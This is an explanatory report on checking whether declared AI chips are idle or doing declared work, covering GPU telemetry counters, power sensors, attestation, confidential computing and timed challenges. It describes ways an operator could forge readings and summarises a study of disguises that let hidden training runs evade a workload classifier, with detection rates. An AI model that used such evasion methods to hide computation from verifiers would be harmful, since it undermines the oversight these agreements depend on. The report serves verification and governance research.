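# On-chip telemetry and timed challenges as ways to show whether a declared AI chip is busy

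## What has to be shown, and to whom

AI chips are the specialized processors on which companies train and run AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100. Several proposals for governing AI, in particular those for agreements between rival states, would require anyone holding large numbers of these chips to declare them to an outside verifier and say what the chips are doing. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips and says that 4,000 of them are idle. The verifier cannot read the operator's software and does not want to take the operator's word. The chips themselves could supply evidence through telemetry (readings from their own counters and sensors) and timed challenges (fresh puzzles that a chip has to solve within a time limit).

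A false claim that 4,000 chips are idle would matter, because it would fall within the scale that international rules could oversee. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts that scale at thousands of AI chips for multiple months. The building housing the chips would be hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100-class chips with a facility of about 10 megawatts, and satellites reliably find facilities larger than that. But finding a facility does not show what its chips are doing.

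Training is the long computation that produces a model by adjusting its numerical weights on large amounts of data. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. A verifier may well want to permit inference and forbid large training runs. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, restricts large-scale training but allows existing AI services to continue.

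Letting the verifier read the code would be the simplest check, but operators have good reasons to refuse. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that code access exposes model weights and architectures, which in some futures would rank among a government's most sensitive secrets. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes an operator who means to break the rules covertly and a verifier who means to steal the operator's weights, code and training data. Other operators and verifiers are less hostile to each other. In Baker and colleagues' account, the operator (their "prover") may be a private company, and the verifier a government body or a third party. A rival state may not accept evidence that satisfies a national regulator.

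### Four claims inside the word "busy"

Whether a chip is busy sounds like a single yes-or-no matter. It runs together at least four claims:

- The chip is idle.
- The chip is running something.
- The chip is running the declared work.
- The chip is running nothing besides the declared work.

The best evidence that a chip is idle is that it has no power. Scher and Thiergart note that a chip that draws no power is no use for a violation. As a fallback, the draft treaty requires the operator to power chips off when the verifying body cannot get enough assurance about what they are doing, and inspectors or other approved mechanisms continually check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt the same fallback and expect it to work even in the worst case, because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. But chips that are off earn nothing and serve nobody, and Scher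 and Thiergart would keep shutdown for emergencies and transitions. An operator may also want its 4,000 chips on standby for a rush of customers. A chip that is on but idle is much harder to vouch for, since it can start a job a moment after the inspector leaves. The evidence therefore has to cover the whole period for which the operator claims idleness.

The claim that a chip is running *something* is the easiest to support and probably the least useful. Electricity use, heat or a rising counter is enough to support it, but none of these identifies the work, since a chip that multiplies random numbers to no purpose also draws power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* considers power meters that detect tampering and report a chip's energy use over time, but adds that such meters cannot attest to internal information about the computation.

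The usual proposal for showing that a chip is running the declared work is to run some of that work again. The operator records enough about each job for someone else to repeat it, a data center that both sides trust repeats a sample, and the results have to match. In Cankaya's design, the operator keeps the records and hands over only short cryptographic fingerprints of them while the work is running. The verifier later demands the records behind a random subset of the fingerprints, and any record the operator has since changed will not match its fingerprint. Rerunning the work still requires the code to enter some machine outside the operator's sole control. Scher and Thiergart describe a lighter version, in which an inspector reviews the code once, measures the chips' power draw while that code runs, and afterwards checks only whether the power draw stays close to this baseline.

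None of this proves the last claim. Suppose the declared work on the other 6,000 chips would fit on 4,500 if the operator programmed it well. The operator could then use the equivalent of 1,500 chips for a secret job, and every declared job would still pass its re-run. To rule this out, the verifier has to check that the declared jobs add up to all the computing the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate goal from checking that the declarations are accurate. It depends on estimating how efficiently a given job could have run on a given cluster, which they list as an open research problem. An operator could exaggerate how inefficiently its software runs and use the spare capacity for undeclared work.

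Even stating the claim exactly is awkward. The research note *notes on software based compute usage verification*, whose author thinks it fairly likely to contain major errors, tries this definition: if the operator computes anything other than the permitted computation during the check, the verifier must report a violation with at least some set probability. The author then finds this too strict, because an operator running a permitted language model also computes the values in its middle layers, which nobody minds. The note falls back on looser wording, that the operator is not doing "very much besides" the allowed computation. This is closer to what a verifier wants but harder to turn into a test.

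The note also treats idleness as a special case of the same claim, in which the permitted computation is empty. This seems the right way to view the 4,000 chips. The operator has declared no work on them, so the verifier has nothing to re-run and no efficiency to estimate, and any activity counts against the declaration. Strong evidence about the other 6,000 chips cannot make up for weak evidence about these. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification scheme catches violations about as often as its weakest part does, because a rational cheater cheats where detection is least likely.

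### The parts of a GPU

A GPU does its arithmetic in thousands of small compute units that work in parallel. Nvidia calls the general-purpose ones CUDA cores. Its GPUs also have tensor cores, which do only matrix multiplication but do it very fast. AI work relies heavily on tensor cores. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which matrix multiplication makes up over 90 percent of the floating-point operations in large language models. A chip can have busy CUDA cores and idle tensor cores, or the reverse, so a "utilization" figure (a reported share of time or capacity in use) is hard to interpret unless we know which units it covers.

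The data for this arithmetic sits in VRAM, the memory attached directly to the GPU. On data-center chips, VRAM is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Whenever a language model runs, its weights must already be in VRAM or be loaded from elsewhere.

A GPU plugs into a host, an ordinary computer with its own processor (CPU), memory and disk, usually over a connection called PCIe. Data moves far more slowly over PCIe than between the GPU and its VRAM. An operator can store a model's weights in the host's memory, but the GPU then has to wait for them to arrive whenever it needs them.

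Telemetry also depends on two layers of software. The driver runs on the host, passes jobs to the GPU and collects its readings. The firmware runs inside the GPU and controls the hardware directly; Nvidia signs it and does not publish its source code. A temperature or utilization figure starts at a sensor or counter, then passes through the firmware, the driver and a program on the host before going over a network to the verifier. The operator owns nearly every stage of this route. According to Monfared and colleagues, someone with administrator rights on the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs.

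### What the verifier can trust

How much of that route the verifier can rely on varies from case to case, and Monfared and colleagues distinguish four settings.

In the hardest case, the verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU. The operator may have modified the firmware or inserted a layer of software that imitates a GPU. The verifier then can't rely on counter readings, because the operator can send any number it likes. It can rely only on what it observes itself, which is whether the answer to a puzzle is right and when it arrived by the verifier's own clock. These observations can still reveal the slowdown when two pieces of work share the same parts of a chip (contention), or the delay when data is no longer in VRAM.

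In another setting, a trusted execution environment protects only the host. This is an isolated part of the host's processor that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Code running there can generate the random challenge, time the answer from beside the GPU instead of across a network, and keep a log that the operator cannot edit. But it cannot control the GPU, so a genuine log may still contain a false utilization figure.

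The host and GPU can also both run in a vendor's confidential-computing mode, which encrypts the traffic between them and provides attestation (a report, signed with a key in the hardware, that identifies the chip and its firmware). This is the first of these setups in which telemetry can be trusted at all, though only as far as the vendor's hardware and firmware can be. Monfared and colleagues say this mode provides basic sealing of telemetry but doesn't guarantee an accurate account of how the GPU uses its resources, so timed challenges might still fill gaps.

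The remaining setting has a trusted host and an untrusted GPU. The authors have in mind small remote sites, or places under a state's own control, where the host is locked against tampering. The verifier can rely on the whole host, including the driver, rather than only a protected part of it. The operator therefore can't falsify a reading as it passes through the driver, though altered firmware could still produce a false one at the source. Challenges from the host give what the authors call coarse-grained telemetry.

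Which of these fits the 10,000 chips depends on who is checking. A regulator checking a domestic company might reasonably settle for confidential computing, but it looks too weak for use between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks the confidentiality it provides is unlikely to withstand every state's capabilities, and Monfared and colleagues point to practical, low-cost breaks and to physical attacks that Nvidia excludes from its protection. Cankaya would not trust any chip, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it had made it domestically. On that view, the verifier should plan for an untrusted host and an untrusted GPU. Monfared and colleagues also concentrate on this case, and they claim only heuristic indicators for it, not proof.

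### A report and a test

Telemetry can run all day without disrupting the chip's work, and it can distinguish one kind of activity from another. A timed challenge does none of these things well. But telemetry is a report that the verifier has to trust. If 4,000 chips report zero utilization, the verifier can't tell from the reports alone whether the chips are idle or their host is running a short program that prints zeros. The verifier therefore has to be able to trust the route the data takes from the sensor.

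A timed challenge uses a chip's known speed to test whether it has free capacity. The verifier sends a task that takes a known amount of work, with a random input so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. It then checks the answer, which for a well-chosen task takes far less computation than finding it, and compares the response time with what that model of chip needs when idle. If the answer is correct and arrives on time, the chip had the capacity the task required available during that period, assuming the answer came from that chip and not from a spare one nearby. The challenge tests only the parts of the chip that the task uses, so a puzzle for the CUDA cores may leave the tensor cores largely untested.

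A slow answer is much less informative than a fast one. Another job may have been competing for the chip, but the network may also have been congested, the chip may have lowered its clock speed because it was hot, or the puzzle may have required a random search that happened to take a long time. The operator can also wait before replying. Because an operator can delay an answer but cannot produce one faster than the hardware allows, a timed challenge can support a claim that a chip is idle, but it cannot establish that the chip is busy or what it is running.

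If a test wrongly flags an honest idle chip once in a thousand tries, one round over the 4,000 chips produces about four false alarms. Cankaya warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, but that cheating becomes easier to hide if everyone gets used to dismissing faults.

A prompt answer to a challenge shows that the chip had free capacity once the challenge arrived, but the operator may have freed it by pausing a secret job and resuming it afterwards. This is harder if the challenge needs the memory that the job is using. The operator can stop a computation in an instant, but a large model's weights fill tens of gigabytes of VRAM, and the operator would have to move them out over PCIe and later bring them back. The verifier can also leave less time between challenges, or make their timing unpredictable, though this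 takes up more of the chip's capacity.

For the 6,000 chips with declared work, the verifier would have to size the challenge to the capacity that work leaves free. A prompt answer would then be evidence against a hidden job, but only if the verifier already knew how much of the chip the declared job needed. Baker and colleagues list that estimate as unsolved.

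## What the chip's own counters and signed reports say

A verifier needs to know what a chip's telemetry measures before it considers whether the telemetry was forged. On Nvidia's chips, most readings come through two pieces of software. The Nvidia Management Library (NVML) comes with the driver, and the command-line tool nvidia-smi prints its values. The Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) adds finer measurements from counters built into the GPU. Both report utilization, but they define it so differently that the same chip can show 100 percent on one counter and less than 1 percent on another.

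### What each reading counts

A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU. A streaming multiprocessor (SM) is a block of the chip with its own CUDA cores and tensor cores, and it runs a kernel's threads in groups called warps. The table draws on Nvidia's documentation: *nvmlUtilization_t* for the headline figures, *Device Queries* for memory, power, clock and temperature, and *Profiling* for the finer activity counters.

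| Reading | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Percent of the last sample period (1/6 of a second to 1 second) in which at least one kernel was running | How much of the chip the kernel used |
| Memory utilization | Percent of the same period in which the GPU was reading or writing its VRAM | How full the VRAM is |
| Memory used | Bytes of VRAM in use | What those bytes hold |
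| SM activity | Share of time in which an SM had at least one warp, averaged over all SMs | Whether the warps were computing or waiting for data |
| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the tensor cores' pipeline was active | Whether a few SMs worked throughout or all of them worked briefly |
| Memory-bandwidth activity | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from VRAM (about 80 percent is the practical maximum) | Which program moved the data |
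| Power | Watts drawn by the GPU and circuitry such as its memory, averaged over one second on most newer chips | Bursts shorter than the average |
| Clock | Current speed of a given part of the chip, in megahertz | Whether that part is doing any work |
| Temperature | Degrees Celsius at a given sensor | Whether the heat comes from work or from poor cooling |

Suppose a kernel runs continuously on one SM of the server version of the H100, which has 132 SMs. By definition, GPU utilization reads 100 percent because a kernel is always running, while SM activity reads about 0.8 percent because it is averaged over all 132 SMs. Nvidia gives a similar example, in which a kernel that fills a fifth of the SMs for the whole interval produces an SM activity of 20 percent. A kernel that fills every SM for a fifth of the interval also produces 20 percent, so the figure doesn't distinguish between the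 two cases.

GPU utilization is therefore close to useless as evidence that a chip is fully occupied with its declared work, because an operator could hold it at 100 percent with a trivial kernel and leave nearly the whole chip free. It is more useful for checking the 4,000 chips that the operator calls idle, since even the smallest kernel pushes the reading to its maximum if it runs continuously. Short kernels are harder to catch, because NVML gives the figure as a whole number and might round a few milliseconds of activity per second down to zero.

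Odd readings can occur even when the operator is honest. When the driver starts, the chip may clean its memory of errors, which can make utilization read high although no customer's job is running. If the operator splits a GPU into several smaller virtual ones (a feature called MIG), NVML doesn't supply the main utilization figures. On some chips, DCGM can't collect every activity counter at once, so it alternates between groups of them. It also returns zeros when a user requests readings too often, so a zero doesn't prove that the chip is idle.

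AMD's chips offer only some of the same readings. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* includes counters for low utilization, but marks the activity of the matrix-multiplication units, AMD's counterpart to tensor cores, as deprecated and unsupported on any platform. A check that depends on tensor activity would need a substitute on AMD hardware, at least with the tool this list covers.

### Idle, loaded, or in full use

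An operator's claim that 4,000 chips are idle could mean that they are empty, or that each has a model loaded and ready for customers' requests. Neither case requires a kernel to run, so GPU utilization, SM activity and tensor activity can all be zero. The amount of memory in use distinguishes these cases. In an example in Nvidia's documentation, two freshly created partitions of a GPU each show 11 mebibytes in use out of about 20,000. A model with 30 billion weights at two bytes each would take up about 60 gigabytes. But the reading doesn't show what the memory holds. A program can reserve memory and put nothing in it, and a secret model takes up as much memory as a declared one of the same size.

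A busy chip's counter readings depend on its workload. When Nvidia's load generator runs matrix multiplications on an A100, the predecessor of the H100, DCGM shows the compute engine active about 97 percent of the time, tensor activity at about 93 percent and memory-bandwidth activity at zero. A language model that writes text for a few users at a time tends to show the opposite pattern, with high memory-bandwidth activity and low tensor activity, because it has to read its weights from VRAM for every new token (a word or part of a word) and does relatively little arithmetic on them. A verifier who looked only at tensor activity would underestimate how busy that chip is.

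Cluster managers already sort chips by such patterns. *Workload Classification & Health States* documents a dashboard from the Kempner Institute, a research institute at Harvard. The dashboard counts a GPU as idle when compute-engine activity, memory-bandwidth activity and a weighted utilization score are all below 5 percent and there is no data transfer. It counts a GPU as doing tensor-heavy computing when tensor activity is at least 50 percent and SM activity is at least 60 percent. The tiny kernel on one SM would fall under "busy, low SM use". A chip with a model loaded but no requests has no category of its own, and it counts as idle because the rules ignore how much memory is in use.

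These thresholds work for finding wasted capacity, but a verifier should not use them. If the operator ran each of the 4,000 chips 4 percent of the time, every chip could pass as idle, yet together they would do as much computing as 160 chips running full time.

Power draw distinguishes busy chips from idle ones less precisely. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) puts the idle draw of an A100 at about 77 watts, while an H100 at full load can draw 700. A reading of 600 watts is clearly too high for an idle chip, but a chip with a reading near the idle level may still be running a light or intermittent job. Researchers have also trained classifiers on combinations of these readings to tell training from other work.

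### How accurate the readings are

Since the H100's generation, NVML has offered a set of metrics called GPM, which provides SM activity (called SM utilization) and tensor activity without installing DCGM. The hardware adds up the underlying counters continuously, so the result includes bursts of work between two readings. The readings must be at least 100 milliseconds apart.

Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, tested these metrics at RWTH Aachen University. They collected data once a minute for four weeks from a cluster with 208 H100s and compared each metric with the chips' power draw. The correlation with power was 0.79 for the older GPU utilization figure, 0.86 for GPM's version of it, and 0.95 for SM utilization. This is some evidence that SM utilization tracks real activity more closely than the older figure, though the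 comparison relies on Nvidia's own energy counter.

The same data also showed SM utilization above GPU utilization, which looked impossible because an SM can't be active when no kernel is running. Wassermann and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the clock. SM utilization is a share of clock cycles, while GPU utilization is a share of time, and an idle chip slows its clock. Suppose a chip is fully busy for 10 percent of a minute at 1,980 megahertz and idles for the rest at 345 megahertz. The busy period contains about 39 percent of the cycles, so SM utilization reads 39 percent. A verifier who took that number as a share of time would think the chip had been almost four times as busy as it was.

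The Aachen group's correction estimates the average clock speed from nvidia-smi samples, uses it to convert the cycles, and divides by the share of time in which kernels were running. The group checked the results on several scientific programs against Nsight Compute, Nvidia's profiling tool. The raw values differed from the profiler's by an average of 28.35 percentage points for SM utilization and 8.74 for SM occupancy, a related metric. After correction, the gaps fell to 2.31 and 0.95 points. The raw gap is only partly measurement error, because the raw figure includes the pauses between kernels and the profiler's figure does not. A threshold in an agreement would therefore have to specify which figure it means. Locking the clock also solves the problem, but it raises energy use or lowers performance.

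The power sensor has more serious limits. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs, including ten H100s and ten A100s. They wrote a program that switches a GPU between high and low power at regular intervals, and compared the reported watts with this pattern. On the cards they had physical access to, they also compared the reported watts with readings from an external meter that took 5,000 samples a second.

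Nvidia's documentation lists the power sensor's accuracy as within 5 watts, but the researchers found an error of roughly 5 percent, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip. The error differs from card to card, probably because the resistors in the sensor vary slightly. On any one card, reported and true power had an almost perfectly linear relationship. This supports Scher and Thiergart's idea of comparing a chip's power draw with a baseline from inspected code, provided that the baseline comes from the same chip. If all 6,000 working chips read 5 percent low, the unreported power would equal that of 300 chips. The errors may largely cancel out over so many chips, but Yang and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed.

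They also found that the sensor does not always measure continuously. On the A100, the reading updates every 100 milliseconds but averages only the last 25, so 75 percent of the chip's activity goes unmeasured. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap, while its default reading is an average over one second. In one demonstration on an A100, the same kernel produced readings from 80 to 200 watts, depending on how its busy periods lined up with the sensor's measurement windows. Across nine realistic workloads, using the reported numbers without correction gave an average energy error of about 39 percent. Repeating the workload with small delays and correcting for the sensor's timing reduced the error to about 5 percent.

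A verifier can't ask an operator to repeat a secret job with delays that would help the measurement, but it can take many readings over days, and random misalignment should then average out for honest work. An operator that wanted to exploit the gaps would have to fit its activity into the unmeasured 75 milliseconds of each cycle. Users can't set when the cycle starts, though a patient operator could perhaps work it out from the readings.

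*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies on NVML's running total of energy instead of one-second averages, which blur the short phases of a model's work. But *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* treats naive use of the total as unreliable on the A100 and H100 because the sensor behind it samples only about a quarter of the runtime. If that is right, adding up the readings can't recover the power use missed during the rest of the runtime.

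Newer hardware doesn't necessarily report power more accurately. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" GPU power reading included the CPU, and presumably its memory too. Ordinary work on the CPU could therefore make an idle GPU look active. The sensor also took measurements during only 20 of every 100 milliseconds.

### From the sensor to the verifier

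A power reading starts at a few small resistors on the GPU's circuit board. Current passes through them on its way to the chip, and a monitoring component measures the voltage across them. The reading then normally passes through firmware, the driver and host software. Activity counters are inside the GPU, but their readings follow a similar route. The operator can interfere at several points.

The operator can alter the power sensor on the board. Yang and colleagues describe hobbyists who already do this, short-circuiting the sensor's resistors so that the card draws more power than its limit allows. The chip's power reading is then too low, and all the software that relies on it passes on a false number. Doing this for 4,000 chips would mean modifying 4,000 boards, and an inspector could find the changes by opening a few servers.

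To change the signed firmware, an operator would need a flaw in the chip's protections or a stolen key, but the driver is much easier to change. The driver keeps the buffer of recent samples that other programs read, and a modified driver could fill that buffer with anything. An operator can also reset the running total of energy to zero without modifying the driver, because reloading the driver restarts the count.

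Forging readings above the driver only requires replacing a program. DCGM's collection service runs with full administrator rights on the host. One ordinary command pauses its profiling counters for every GPU on that machine, and the readings come back blank. Engineers have a legitimate reason to do this, since Nvidia's developer tools need the same counters. A verifier would therefore have to agree in advance on how many blanks it will accept and when. Software that forwards the readings, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent, also runs on the host and draws on DCGM, so it can't correct a number that was false when it arrived.

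Some of this information is also available from the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer in most servers that monitors the hardware without depending on the GPU driver. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) takes readings on a server with two recent Nvidia GPUs, ten times a second through NVML and once a second through the controller. Subtracting the power of the GPUs, processor and memory from the server's total leaves a remainder for fans, conversion losses and other parts. If an operator forged low GPU readings, this remainder would grow without an obvious reason. The operator also controls the management controller and could forge both sets of readings, but would have to make them agree.

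### What attestation proves

Attestation works roughly as follows:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and certifies the matching public key.
2. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
3. The chip measures itself, which means that it computes cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
4. The chip signs these measurements together with the random number.
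5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with reference values for approved firmware.

In Nvidia's version of the last step, Nvidia's remote service compares the measurements with reference files that the company generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia therefore supplies the key and the reference values, and also decides the result. A rival state would at least want to do the comparison itself, but it would still rely on Nvidia's keys.

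A pass establishes that a genuine chip with a known identity holds approved firmware and settings. If all 4,000 chips return valid reports with 4,000 different keys, the operator can't be imitating some of them in software or counting one chip twice. The reports don't show where the chips are, because the operator could forward the random number to a chip in another building. They also don't show what the chips are doing. Starting a training run changes neither the firmware nor the settings that the chip measures, so a chip can pass whether it is idle or at full load.

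Attestation makes telemetry somewhat more credible, since approved firmware should report its counters as Nvidia designed them. But NVML's calls for utilization, power and temperature return unsigned numbers, which the operator's driver can change after they leave the attested firmware. To rule out such changes, the chip would have to sign the readings along with the verifier's random number, or the verifier would need to attest the host's software too.

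### What confidential computing adds

Confidential-computing mode partly provides the second option. It runs the host's software in a protected virtual machine with an encrypted link to the GPU. A monitoring program inside the virtual machine could read NVML and sign the results before the rest of the host handles them.

Vendors designed this arrangement for a customer who rents a server and distrusts its owner. Here the operator may be both customer and owner, and encryption alone doesn't stop the operator from loading a dishonest monitoring program into its own virtual machine. Attestation therefore has to cover that program, and both sides have to agree beforehand on what it contains.

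On the H100, full confidential mode disables the hardware performance counters behind SM, tensor and memory-bandwidth activity, because they could leak details of the protected work. NVML can still report how much protected GPU memory is in use. A developer mode turns the counters back on but removes protections. A verifier therefore has to choose between detailed readings that the operator can forge and better-protected readings that give less detail about the work. The published physical attacks on such protections matter for both kinds of reading, because the operator has the chips in its own building.

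## Laboratory tests of telemetry against operators who hide work

An operator can mislead a verifier even when the readings are genuine, because the operator decides what each chip runs and can rearrange a forbidden training run so that its power draw, memory use and utilization resemble those of permitted work. Measuring how well this works requires an experiment in which one side builds a detector and the other tries to evade it.

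Earlier studies identified jobs on research clusters, where nobody was trying to hide their work. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) describes how to identify the programs running on a rack of computers from a single power sensor. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents recordings of 3,430 labeled training jobs. Its best classifier used seven GPU readings and correctly identified which of 26 types of neural network was being trained about 93 percent of the time.

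*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the main test against an operator who hides work. Rahman is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and Tajdari is at the University of Virginia. They presented the study at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026.

### How the study worked

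The researchers took nine readings from NVML once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, SM and memory clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They did not use DCGM's finer counters, such as tensor activity. NVML readings are available on every recent Nvidia GPU, and collecting them barely slows the chip, whereas a profiler-based method that the paper cites adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time.

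The tests covered nine GPU models from four generations of Nvidia hardware. Six were data-center chips, including versions of the A100, H100, H200 and B200, and three were consumer cards. Some jobs ran on one GPU and others on servers with up to eight. The 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total.

| Class of work | Runs | What the runs contained |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | 446 ordinary, 421 disguised |
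| Inference | 352 | 264 language models, 49 image classification, 39 other uses such as speech recognition |
| Other | 185 | 65 scientific computing, 36 cryptocurrency mining, 36 rendering or video, 34 idle, 14 miscellaneous |

Training and inference differ in how their load varies over time. In training, a model processes a batch of data (the forward pass), works back through its layers to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass), and then updates the weights. Inference has only the forward pass. Average load doesn't reliably separate the two. The Kempner Institute dashboard, for example, puts both training and large-scale inference under the label "tensor-heavy". Rahman and Tajdari also found that 101 of the 286 non-training set-ups they tried on an H100 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range of training.

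Their classifier therefore uses how the readings change over time. The researchers cut each recording into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power, how much it varied and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classified the window. In the version they propose to deploy, one forest separates machine learning from other work, and a second separates training from inference. The second forest ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so that an operator can't fool it just by matching the levels of a typical inference job.

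To measure overall accuracy, the researchers divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and rotated the groups. All windows from one run stayed in the same group, so no run was in both the training and test data. The training data could include another run of the same program, though, which makes the test easier.

The classifier distinguished training from all other work with 98.2 percent accuracy over 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs, including most of the disguised ones. It caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

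The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware when it had been trained on enough different GPU models. Trained on eight models and tested on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate on undisguised work. But classifiers trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50 percent on data-center chips.

The runs averaged under three minutes, much shorter than real training. Some features describe how a job fills the GPU's memory in its first 30 seconds, which a verifier who started watching halfway through a month-long training run would miss.

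### Five rounds of hiding and detecting

The researchers acted as both evader and defender. In each round they designed disguises to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on examples of them. The five rounds produced twenty families of disguise. In the last round, the evader could also study the inner workings of the previous classifier (white-box access).

To see how the classifier would handle a new kind of disguise, the researchers trained it on ordinary work and all but one family of disguises, then tested it on the family they had left out.

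| Round | General kind of disguise | Caught by the previous classifier | Caught after retraining, with the tested family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altering the pattern of utilization | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining earlier methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
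| 4, several GPUs | Spreading the signs of training across chips | 71–100% | About 100% |
| 5 | White-box disguises | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had seen examples of a family of disguises, it caught all the training in that family, in every round. It was less reliable on new disguises. Average detection of a left-out family was 95.2 percent without the two white-box families and 92.2 percent with them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) gives 98.2 percent as the average for left-out disguises, but that figure is the overall accuracy across the whole collection of runs.

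Five of the twenty families had detection rates below 90 percent. The lowest rate, 42.6 percent, was for a white-box disguise that mixes a little training into a lot of inference and uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA leaves a fainter trace than full training, but it also limits how far the operator can change the model. An operator could use it to modify an existing model but could hardly use it to build a frontier model from nothing. Poor detection of this disguise might be acceptable under an agreement that restricts only large training runs, but not under one that also forbids secret modifications.

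The second-worst result may be more worrying because the disguise requires no knowledge of the classifier. Detection was 59.1 percent for training that simply keeps utilization low, a disguise from the first round. The researchers tested only one version of it, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Rahman and Tajdari describe white-box access as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. The blog post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* argues instead that rival states would each insist on inspecting the detector before relying on it, so an operator under a treaty would have white-box access from the start. The post suggests publishing the method and keeping only the timing and choice of measurements secret. The objection seems right for an agreement between states. A domestic regulator could keep its classifier private,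 unless it used the one from this study, which the researchers have released so that others can attack it.

The results for several GPUs are the most encouraging, since a large training run needs many chips that constantly exchange data. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of the training in each of the four left-out families that used several GPUs. But those families date from the fourth round, before the evader had white-box access, and none used more than eight GPUs. The disguises also relied on PyTorch, a standard programming framework for AI, and the researchers didn't test an operator who writes custom GPU programs, as a well-funded state might.

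### How 98 percent and 43 percent can both be true

The 98.2 percent and 43 percent figures come from different tests. In the first, the classifier could learn from other runs with the same disguises, while in the second it had no examples of the family it was tested on. A single test could also produce both figures, because overall accuracy depends on how much of each kind of work the test contains. The counts below are invented to come close to the study's overall rates.

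| Work in the window | Windows | Classified correctly | Classified wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference and other non-training work | 3,800 | 3,684 | 116 |
| Training that is easy to recognize | 6,100 | 6,093 | 7 |
| Training under the worst disguise | 100 | 43 | 57 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,820 | 180 |

The classifier's overall accuracy is 98.2 percent, even though it misses more than half of the best-hidden training. Those 57 misses lower accuracy by only about half a percentage point because the most effective disguise makes up 1 percent of the windows. In a real inspection, the operator chooses the mix and could use that disguise for all its secret training. The verifier's detection rate would then be 43 percent, regardless of the classifier's accuracy on other windows.

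False alarms make this worse. If 100 of the 6,000 working chips were training under this disguise and the other 5,900 were doing permitted work, one window from each chip would produce about 43 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so about four in five alarms would be false. This assumes that the study's rates apply to single windows. The verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability from the classifier before raising an alarm, but it will then miss more training.

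Watching for longer might help, but the classifier's errors probably aren't random. If they were, a chip flagged 43 percent of the time would soon stand out from one flagged 3 percent of the time, because each chip supplies 2,880 half-minute windows a day. Instead, the classifier may flag an honest but unusual program in nearly every window and miss a well-disguised one just as consistently. The study also didn't include inference for many users at once, which is likely to be the main work of a commercial data center, so the false alarm rate there could be quite different from 3 percent.

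### Idle chips and lightly loaded ones

The study tests whether a chip is training, not whether it is idle. It groups the 34 idle runs with rendering and cryptocurrency mining in the "other" class and gives no separate result for them. A classifier could mistake every idle chip for one serving customers and still score 100 percent on detecting training. The 98.2 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about the 4,000 chips that are supposed to be idle.

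Two of the disguises leave a chip idle or lightly used for much of the time. One family pads training with idle time, up to 95 percent of the total. The classifier caught an average of 97.6 percent of this training when that family was left out of its training data, so a chip that trains between long idle periods does not necessarily escape detection. The classifier caught 59.1 percent of training at low utilization, which makes this the more promising option for an operator who wants a chip to look almost unused.

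Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, provide better evidence on idleness itself, although they were studying wasted energy and nobody was hiding work. They collected NVML and DCGM readings every second for 31 days from 756 GPUs on an academic cluster, and distinguished three states:

- In deep idle, no program is loaded and the GPU draws its baseline power.
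- In "execution-idle", a program is loaded, but for at least five seconds every available measure of compute and memory activity stays below 5 percent and data traffic stays below 1 gigabyte per second.
- In active execution, a program is loaded and activity is above those limits.

An L40S, a data-center GPU, drew about 35 watts in deep idle and about 110 watts with an inactive program loaded. Lei and colleagues also found clearly higher power with a program loaded on the other five types of GPU they examined. A verifier can therefore use power as well as memory to check a claim that a chip is empty. If the operator says nothing is loaded on the 4,000 chips, a steady 110 watts on an L40S would contradict that claim.

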